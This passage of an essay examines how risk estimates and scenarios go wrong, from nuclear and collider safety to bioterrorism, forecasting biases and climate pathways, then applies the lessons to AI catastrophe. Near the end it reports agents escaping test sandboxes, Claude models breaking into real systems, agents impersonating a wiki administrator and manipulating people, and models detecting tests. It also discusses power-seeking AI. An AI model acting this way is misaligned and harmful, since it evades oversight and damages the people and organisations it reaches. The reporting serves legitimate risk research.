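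Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of the time did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

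Probability estimates can be wrong because of a routine shortcut in the calculation. Almost all software for probabilistic risk assessment reduces a fault tree to the smallest combinations of failures that could cause the accident, then estimates the total probability from those. *Can We Trust PSA?* compared this shortcut with another method of calculation and found that the shortcut gave wrong answers in a significant proportion of cases.

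Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the RHIC collider at Brookhaven might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. A safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one flaw. That is over a million times the calculated risk.

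Physicists had argued that RHIC was safe because natural collisions in space would already have destroyed planets or stars if such collisions were dangerous. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe, because nobody would be alive on a destroyed planet to notice. They corrected for this effect and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit, so the flaw in the argument had not led physicists to understate the danger.

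The total depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. If the reader in the first example puts it at one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admitted that few people would claim to know this number, but they used the formula to show what a defender of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN would have to believe about it. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume this without an argument. Many physicists would probably find 0.15% absurdly high, since a mistake in one proof of safety does not create a mechanism for destroying the planet, but that belief also needs an argument, which might itself be wrong.

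The LHC's safety analysis dealt with this better than a single calculation could, because each of its arguments covers the failure of the ones before it. Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes would decay at once. They added that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so any made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of odds below 1 in 10^40, but human reasoning is not reliable enough to support that figure.

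One objection is that the same reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the 10% chance that they are right raises the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

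The correction matters most for tiny probabilities, such as General Electric's 1 in 400 trillion for a failed reactor shutdown. It matters less for larger estimates, such as the Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000. If we assume, for illustration, a 10% chance that the study had a serious flaw and a true rate of 1 in 1,000 if it did, the combined estimate is about 1 in 7,000. This is about three times the study's figure and still within its stated uncertainty.

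### Attackers who respond to defences

Estimating the probability of a terrorist attack is different from estimating the probability that a pump will fail, because terrorists choose their weapons and targets. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of attacks with 28 biological agents. It used a long event tree in which experts gave the probability of each step, including the attackers' choice of target and agent. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

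Suppose, for example, that experts think an attacker would use agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, with a probability of 80%, and agent B, which would kill 800, with a probability of 20%. The expected toll is 960 deaths. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts the deaths from A to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 240, and the vaccine seems to save 720 lives. But an attacker who knows about the vaccine and wants to kill as many people as possible will switch from A to B. The toll then falls only from 1,000 to 800, so the vaccine saves 200 lives.

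The National Research Council proposed three alternatives that calculate which choice best serves the attacker's aims, instead of relying on experts' estimates of how likely each choice is. In one, the attacker chooses after seeing which defences the government has paid for. The council also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers, as a cheap way to discover what planners have overlooked. It criticised the disease models for requiring data that did not exist for many of the agents, which made the detail in their results illusory.

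*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a journal commentary by five committee members, further argued that the method multiplies many small probabilities and so makes each threat look insignificant. Before September 2001, it said, the method would have dismissed an attack on the World Trade Center with aircraft. This argument is less convincing, because any single detailed scenario is improbable and a correct event tree allows for this by adding up all the scenarios. The method would mislead officials only if they looked at each scenario separately, or if the experts' probabilities were too low.

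DHS (2008) rejected much of the review. It replied that intelligence analysts had already considered the attackers' aims when estimating probabilities, and that other risk specialists thought the approach reasonable. It also objected that the alternatives assume attackers know which choice will do the most damage, which even the US government could not always predict. It noted that the committee's chair, Parnell, had been promoting one of the recommended models at conferences.

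DHS was right that a model of a perfectly informed attacker describes the worst case, not the likely one, and the committee accepted that its version was very conservative. But DHS did not answer the main objection, which is that even an analyst's shrewd judgement of today's attackers depends on today's defences. To estimate what a new vaccine would achieve, someone has to ask the analyst again or model how attackers would respond.

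### Numbers as targets and reassurance

Organisations also use estimates in ways that make them less reliable. Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, argue that engineers often treat risk assessment as a compliance task. In their view, once people call a danger a "risk", critics have to prove that it is unacceptable, and the danger can remain during years of analysis. Analysts also tend to leave out factors that nobody can quantify. They suspect that risk task forces and "ethics watchdogs" in industries such as AI can create an appearance of caution while the danger continues. The paper argues for these effects but does not measure them, and organisations can also use a list without probabilities to reassure people, as NASA did with its Critical Items List.

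The historical cases support part of the argument. The odds of failure that NASA's managers gave for the Shuttle reflected the reliability they required more than what analysis had found. Nuclear regulators in the 1960s set a goal of one in a million for major accidents, and manufacturers produced estimates that easily met it. When an estimate has to fall below a limit, analysts have a reason to question the assumptions that raise it and accept those that lower it.

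Managers often give less weight to unwelcome estimates. The lecture slides *Weaknesses and Failures* note that decision makers dislike wide uncertainty ranges, and that a predicted failure sways them much less than one they have seen. NASA disregarded the record of solid-fuel boosters, and TEPCO set aside its trial tsunami calculation. NASA also stopped using PRA on Apollo after it gave a very pessimistic estimate. That estimate was badly wrong, so managers are not always mistaken to ignore high estimates. But if an organisation keeps the low estimates and discards the high ones, its published estimates will be too low on average, even if every analyst is honest.

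### The defence of quantitative risk assessment

Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, argues that critics of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) concentrate on the wrong result. He writes that experienced analysts look for the accidents that contribute most to the total risk and for the uncertainties, and become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower. They use PRA to find out how a system can fail and what to fix first. He argues that decisions should be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning that officials also keep traditional safety requirements such as backup systems and safety margins. He also thinks nobody should use a PRA until independent experts have reviewed it.

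One of Apostolakis's examples is an early probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the Shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers working without probabilities had identified 313 ways the units could fail and put 106 of them on the critical list. The PRA showed that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the danger, and that two of those were not on the list. Another example is a PRA of the US Army's chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele in Utah, which showed that the main danger to workers was vapour building up and igniting in an airlock. The Army was still building the plant, so it added a vent and limited how long any item could stay in the airlock. The second example is more persuasive because Apostolakis can name the finding, the change and how the change prevents the accident.

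The table compares totals with rankings in the cases where both can be judged.

| Assessment | Total | Ranking of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Probably too low | Right about small leaks, transients and human error |
| Shuttle study, 1995 | About right | Emphasised boosters and engines, but foam caused the next loss |
| Old earthquake list for Fukushima | Too low by a factor of about 1,000 for the 2011 wave | Left out the earthquake that happened |
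| Ammonia plant, six teams | Frequencies up to 25,000-fold apart | Good agreement on the least likely accident, less on the most likely |

The defence that rankings are more reliable than totals holds for some errors but not others. If an analyst overestimates every failure rate by a factor of two, this changes the total without affecting the order. But an error in one item can shift it between the bottom and the top of the list, as happened with foam on the Shuttle, and a missing item has no rank. The total in the 1995 Shuttle study was better than the ranking, the reverse of the pattern Apostolakis describes.

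The ammonia exercise supports the defence less strongly than its summary suggests. Lauridsen and colleagues reported that all six teams ranked a burst truck tank as the least likely accident, though one team's figure for the ten-inch pipe seems to be even lower. Four teams ranked the ship unloading arm as the most likely to fail, but another ranked it seventh out of eleven, so the plant's owner would have received different advice about what to repair first depending on which team it hired. The teams' rankings still varied much less than their frequency estimates. They were also better than the ranking from the seventh team, which counted the independent failures needed for each accident without considering how likely those failures were, and placed the burst truck tank among the most likely accidents.

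Peer review is also less of a safeguard than Apostolakis implies. The Lewis Committee reviewed the Reactor Safety Study and could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. Apostolakis himself says that PRA handles badly or omits several factors, including operators who make an accident worse, design errors and an organisation's attitude to safety. Such factors contributed to Three Mile Island and both Shuttle losses, and omitting them distorts the ranking of risks as well as the estimate of total risk.

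Officials also use the totals, whatever analysts advise. Japanese nuclear operators can cite a low core damage frequency to show that they meet a safety goal, and European planners can use a calculated risk of death to decide how close to a chemical plant people may live. A correct ranking is not enough for these decisions, because an estimate that is a thousand times too low can let an unsafe plant meet the goal or allow homes too close to it.

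## How scenarios go wrong

The old estimate of the tsunami probability at Fukushima was too low by a factor of a thousand. A scenario with no probability attached can't be wrong in that way, but its readers still form an impression of how likely it is, and experiments have found several ways in which that impression goes wrong.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because the scenario comes true only if every part does. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and with ten such steps it falls to about 11%.

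In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed that even professional forecasters can get this backwards. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The table gives the geometric means of the answers to this question, a second one put to the forecasters and one put to students.

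| Outcome | Suggested cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpowers suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 North Americans (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The error is clear without knowing what happened in 1983. The forecasters thought an invasion and a suspension together were more than three times as likely as a suspension, even though every future with both events includes a suspension. Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, they could not have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

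Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are together. If an invasion had a 2% chance of happening and a 20% chance of leading to a suspension of diplomatic relations, the chance of both would be 0.4%. A forecaster who starts from the 20% and adjusts too little will overestimate the chance of both.

They chose questions likely to produce the error, so their results do not show how common it is. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that people do not make the error with most combinations of events, and that when they do, the cause is random variation in their estimates. Random variation could explain many individual errors, but it less obviously explains a threefold gap between the averages of two groups.

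The wording of the question also makes a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. Only 25% did so when the question was how many men out of 100, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. Planners could ask about scenarios in the same way, as a number of cases out of 100.

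Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake. They multiply the probabilities of the steps in a scenario such as *AI 2027*, get a small number and conclude that the outcome is improbable. But that number is the probability of one path, and other paths may lead to the same outcome. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge odds from stories favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. If a plan can fail in 30 independent ways, each with a 2% chance, it has a 45% chance of failing, though any single story of its failure would be unconvincing. Industrial catastrophes, too, can often come about in many unlikely ways. Unlike a scenario, which follows one path, a fault tree adds up all the paths that analysts have thought of.

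### Imagining many futures

Writing several scenarios may keep people from mistaking one story for the whole future. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the effect of multiple scenarios on experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, Tetlock asked the experts to imagine many ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after.

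Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had worked through increasingly specific stories, in which Quebec seceded, the Atlantic provinces clung to Ontario and Alberta considered joining the United States. Each story was vivid enough to seem likely and made the other possibilities hard to keep in mind. The mechanics had made a similar error when they thought a cause of car trouble more important if a fault tree split it into two branches.

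Tetlock had sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes generally forecast better. But LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the exercises inflated the foxes' probabilities more than the hedgehogs', and specialists' more than those of well-informed outsiders. The inflation was greatest among foxes who specialised in the country concerned. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, the hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while the foxes moved towards their estimates from the exercise.

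Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but the estimates would still be distorted, because scenarios of change gained more than scenarios in which things stayed the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada stays as it is and 10% for each of three kinds of break-up. After the exercise, the expert gives 74% to Canada staying as it is and 28% to each kind of break-up, which adds up to 158%. Rescaling these figures puts the chance of some kind of break-up at 53%, up from 30%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

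The exercises also seem to have made the forecasts less accurate, since the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte rightly calls this evidence limited. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by just over one percentage point, and the higher estimates might have looked reasonable if the result had been slightly different. But probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong regardless of the outcome.

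### Whether scenarios cure overconfidence

Inflated probabilities could help someone who starts out too sure of one future. Schoemaker argued in 1993 that scenario planning has this psychological benefit because it uses other biases, including the tendency to believe detailed stories, to counteract overconfidence.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) summarises the experimental evidence. Schoemaker had business students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and give a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios. This is an improvement if the ranges were too narrow before, as ranges in risk assessments often are. But there was no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they had thought about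 the question for longer.

Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group in 1996 and found the opposite. Psychology students forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. The two studies measured confidence differently, and Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

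Phadnis and colleagues then tested people who had real decisions to make. They ran workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Executives, government planners and other specialists judged each investment before the workshop, after a morning spent on one scenario, and after hearing about the other scenarios.

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
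|---|---|---|
| Pairs of judgements compared | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 55% | 69% |
| Confidence before | 46% "highly certain" | 0.811 on average |
| Confidence after | 46% "highly certain" | 0.814 on average |

The experts changed more than half of their judgements, but their average confidence did not change. After working on a single scenario, they judged investments that had been useful in that scenario more favourably and those that had not less favourably. By the end they also preferred investments that the agency could adapt later, which is a sensible response to an uncertain future. Like Schoemaker, the researchers had no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. The researchers also could not tell whether the new judgements were better, since the investments were meant to last for decades.

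Seeing a contrasting scenario can even make people more confident in their first predictions. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting research, describes this effect in experiments in which people predicted demand for mobile phones from past sales and a computer's forecast. In the same experiments, those who read an optimistic scenario made larger changes to the computer's forecast. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios automatically, still describes the evidence as mixed on whether scenario planning counters bias. That seems right, because scenarios clearly change what people think, but no one has shown that they reliably correct overconfidence.

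### One vivid case

Many planners fix on one scenario and never compare several. British officials prepared for influenza and had little ready for a coronavirus. In 1976 the memory of the 1918 pandemic influenced an American decision about a virus that had killed one person. Brookings (2020) recommends thinking about possibilities to avoid some of the errors people make with probabilities, but warns policymakers against anchoring on a specific scenario and against exotic or emotionally fraught ones.

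Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, explain why the scenarios planners choose so often resemble the last disaster or the current news. People think an event more likely when they can easily recall or picture something like it, so planners risk building their scenarios around present economic conditions and current media concerns. Every scenario also depends on its writers' beliefs about what causes what, which may be false. Goodwin and Wright still see an advantage over statistical forecasts, because planners who work through how causes might interact can think of events missing from the historical record.

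### Spending and scoring

A government has no basis for dividing its money among scenarios without probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that a health ministry can afford either a stock of antiviral drugs that would save 100,000 lives in an influenza pandemic, or laboratories that would save 20,000 in a coronavirus pandemic. The drugs are the better choice unless a coronavirus pandemic is more than five times as likely as an influenza pandemic. The ministry therefore needs some estimate of how the two probabilities compare, even if it can't put an exact number on either.

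Planners often reply that organisations should look for measures that help in every scenario. In the transport workshops, for example, participants divided 100 points among the investments in each scenario and vetoed those they thought wasteful. They then picked out the investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. This works for part of a budget, but other investments were useful in one future and wasteful in another, and choosing among those requires judging which future is more likely. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) notes that experts can estimate the probabilities of scenarios or simply rank them by likelihood, and a ranking would often be enough to rule out a bad choice.

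Another problem is loose wording, which makes it impossible to establish later whether a scenario came true. Shell's "Next Wave" gave an oil price and a date, which anyone could check. Its later warning of political tension in the developing world would have fitted almost any year. The experts Tetlock studied excused their failed forecasts by saying, for example, that they had been right too early or had only just missed. Scenario writers hardly need such excuses, because they can say they were not making predictions.

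Readers have little protection against this. LeCompte reports that Tetlock thinks the public rarely checks forecasts and instead judges them by simple signs of quality, such as the forecaster's fame or the amount of detail, which may be linked to lower accuracy.

### The climate panel's scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The team, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, deliberately gave them no probabilities and recommended none over the others. A year later the IPCC used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

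The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that officials could not judge the danger from a range alone, and that users would make up their own odds if the experts did not provide them. For example, a reader who thinks every temperature in the IPCC's range is equally likely will put the chance of more than 5°C at 18%, while one who thinks the middle of the range is most likely, with the odds falling steadily to zero at either end, will put it at about 7%.

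Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They said that scientists normally base probabilities on repeated measurements, and that no such measurements exist for the social and political choices that will determine emissions. Any odds, they argued, would be expert opinion and would make the future look better understood than it is.

They were right that nobody can count how often the twenty-first century turns out a certain way. But engineers also rely on expert opinion when data are scarce, and they can show their uncertainty by giving a range of probabilities. A more serious problem is that the odds depend on what governments do, and governments may change their policies after reading the scenarios. The American assessment of bioterrorism had the same problem, because attackers respond to defences. Researchers can partly avoid this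 problem by estimating how likely each level of emissions is if governments adopt no new climate policies, and again if they adopt a particular set.

The next generation of scenarios gave Schneider's argument some support. In 2011 researchers published four pathways for climate models to use. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed rapid population growth, heavy coal use and no climate policy. Its designers meant it as a high case, but many later studies called it "business as usual" and presented its results as what would happen if governments did nothing. In the other three pathways the extra heating levelled off or fell, so RCP8.5 was the obvious contrast. It also suited climate modellers, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

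In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and asked researchers to stop presenting it as the most likely outcome. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 closely and that it was still useful for planning to mid-century. But the pathways differ much less in the early years than later, so a good match by 2020 is weak evidence of how much coal will be used in 2100. Attaching probabilities to the scenarios might not have prevented the misuse, since "business as usual" was a convenient label, but it would have made the misuse easier to challenge.

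### The planners' own test

Many scenario planners would say that most of these criticisms apply the wrong standard, and that people should judge a scenario by what it makes them notice. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) quotes the strategist Herman Kahn's reply to critics who thought scenarios could be misleading and even dangerous. Kahn wrote that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device" and called it a way to stimulate and discipline the imagination. He argued that critics should blame an unrealistic scenario on its own faults and not on the method. Wack likewise wanted his scenarios to change what Shell's managers took for granted.

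This is a reasonable test for an exercise or a planning workshop, and a scenario can pass it even if its events never happen. Planners still need to know something about the odds. In an interview for Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), the foresight researcher Peter Scoblic criticised practitioners who treat the future as though nothing could be known about it. People have limited time, and a scenario that draws their attention to one danger may draw it away from a likelier one.

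It is also possible to pass the test on the day and change very little, as happened with Exercise Alice.

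## Which practices carry over to estimating AI catastrophe

Rasmussen's team could estimate how often a reactor would lose its cooling because engineers had decades of experience with pumps, pipes and valves. People who estimate the danger from AI have no failure data on components. AI systems also lack a stable design, independent parts and a clear boundary.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but cannot divide a modern AI model this way. Developers produce a model by fitting billions of numbers to data, so they have no blueprint of its internal logic, as Touzet and colleagues note. Developers also keep changing the design by retraining and replacing models, and a model may reach its goal in a way nobody anticipated.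 Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

Copies of one AI model share all their weaknesses, whereas two pumps in a reactor only sometimes fail together. A model's abilities also tend to improve together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is good at writing malicious software and is therefore probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The harm an AI system does also depends on who uses it, what tools it has and how well its targets defend themselves, so an analyst has to consider these as well as the system itself.

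These are partly differences of degree. NASA kept modifying the Shuttle, and the operators at Three Mile Island switched off pumps that were working. AI even has one advantage, because developers can run the same model on the same task thousands of times and record everything it does. But a failure rate measured in tests may not hold in real use, especially if the model can detect a test.

### Splitting the risk into stages

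The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known staged estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the chance that, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave each stage a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
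| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| AI that does not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's input probabilities multiply to 5.1%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the result.

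| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original figures | 5.1% |
| First five stages ten points lower | 1.8% |
| First five stages ten points higher | 12% |
| First two stages certain | 9.9% |

A ten-point disagreement is modest on questions like these, but the results differ by a factor of almost seven. The last row matters more now than it did in 2022, because AI progress has made the first two stages look much more likely. The remaining dispute is mostly about how hard it is to build AI that does not seek power, and whether people could stop AI that does.

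People who multiply the probabilities of successive stages often forget to raise the later ones after assuming that the earlier stages happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI danger, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Suppose a forecaster gives each of six stages 50%, but thinks the true figure could equally well be 25% or 75%. If the uncertainties about the stages are independent, the chance of all six is 1.6%. But if one underlying fact, such as how hard AI is to control, makes all six figures 25% or all six 75%, the chance is 8.9%. Each stage that happens makes the 75% case more likely, so the forecaster should give the second stage 62.5% if the first happens, and the sixth about 75% if the first five do. This resembles a common-cause failure in a fault tree.

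The number of stages also affects the final estimate. A forecaster who won't go above 90% for any stage will get an overall probability of at most 53% with six stages and 28% with twelve. The choice of stages is partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides much the same argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

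Carlsmith's estimate also covers only one kind of catastrophe. It leaves out, for example, people deliberately using AI to cause mass deaths, so even if every probability he multiplies were correct, the result would understate the total danger from AI.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates argued that averages mislead when the probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates is right that the results are skewed, since in the example with unrelated uncertainties the average is 1.6% but the median is only 0.7%. However, someone who has to decide without knowing which world they are in should use the average, because the few dangerous worlds contribute most of the risk.

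Splitting the estimate into stages is still useful, because it shows whether people disagree about when advanced AI will arrive or, as in the 2022 tournament, mainly about what it would do.

### Mapping the pathways

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted PRA so that the analyst starts with a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than with a list of components. For each item, the analyst traces paths forwards to possible harms, as in an event tree, and backwards from serious harms to whatever would make them possible, as in a fault tree. The analyst records the assumptions behind each path and rates its likelihood and severity in broad bands rather than exact figures.

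An invented example shows why broad bands make sense. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model can help with a certain attack, a 1% chance that someone then misuses it and a 10% chance that the misuse causes serious harm. Multiplying these gives about a 1 in 1,100 chance of serious harm. If the last two figures could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 120.

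Working through fixed headings should make it easier to notice missing branches, the problem in Fischhoff's experiment. But it produces very many paths. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as systematic but potentially overwhelming.

Murray and colleagues choose a smaller set of scenarios and quantify them. For a cyberattack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They first estimate these figures without AI, then ask experts how much each would change if a model reached a given score on a relevant test. With invented figures, 100 attackers making five attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $10 million of damage per success, would cause $100 million of damage a year. If AI increased the number of attackers by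 half and doubled both the attempts and the success rate, the damage would rise sixfold to $600 million, even though no single factor more than doubled. The experts give a range for each figure, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to estimate a range for the total.

Unlike Carlsmith's method, this one can be checked against recorded harm. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and the recorded damage hardly changes, something in the model is probably wrong. The record is less informative for rarer harms. By the 3/n rule, twenty years without a biological attack of a given size would exclude only rates above 15% a year.

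Jackson and colleagues drew their list of open problems from a workshop with 22 experts and from their own later analysis. Murray and Wisakanto are co-authors, so some of the problems are weaknesses they acknowledge in their own methods. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Correcting this takes a lot of work, because ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related. Most models also assume that attackers and defenders do not adapt, a fault the National Research Council found in the American bioterrorism assessment.

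The workshop suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds because analysts can model only a few scenarios. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe enough needs an upper bound, which more scenarios of the same kind will not provide.

Few experts know both AI and fields such as virology, so researchers have also tried using language models as substitute experts. The models' answers sometimes correlate well with those of human experts, but the method is circular because the models are the kind of system being assessed.

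The workshop favoured building several models of the same danger and comparing them. Participants thought agreement on which safeguard works best might matter more than agreement on the total risk. The ammonia exercise supports using several teams, but it gives less reason to expect agreement on rankings, because its teams differed on those too.

Touzet and colleagues want fixed requirements alongside the estimates, just as nuclear regulators required containment buildings regardless of the calculated odds of an accident. They call for research into AI that developers can prove is safe, because nobody can yet guarantee how an opaque model will behave. Meanwhile, developers can limit a model's access to other systems, but those limits can also fail.

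### Counting precursors

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such failures. In each, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity test. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Staff collecting material for the evaluator METR then noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe.

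The NRC's precursor study used reactor-years as its denominator. For these AI incidents, the rate depends heavily on which denominator is used. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The larger set includes many kinds of work that probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so its low rate is not good evidence of safety. A better denominator would be the time AI agents spend with both the access and the opportunity to do harm.

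Estimating how close each incident came to catastrophe is even harder. After the Browns Ferry fire, analysts knew which pumps were still available, yet their estimates differed by a factor of about a hundred. Nobody can list the safeguards between one intrusion and a global disaster. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they are closer to one precursor than to four. The models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public versions, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use.

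Other companies' incidents are harder still to count. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major cases of agents escaping their test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to collaborate on tasks and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did. In another, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities to manipulate people. Anthropic's account of four incidents involving Claude alone appeared on the same day as Moody's article, so even the number of incidents varies by source.

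Disclosures like these can show which safeguards fail, but they cannot yet be used to estimate how often incidents occur. Developers would first need a shared definition of an incident, a duty to report every one promptly, and a record of how much their agents run with dangerous access. The NRC's precursor study depended on a legal duty to report. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR recommended that the company improve its incident tracking.

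Companies have reasons not to report, and participants in the workshop suggested legal protection for those that report in good faith. They also wanted a neutral body to collect the reports, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They said NASA's system grew out of companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators.

Even complete reports would describe only past models. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that deaths caused by AI are too few to show a trend, and that a trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction because it would reflect current technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

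### Outside review

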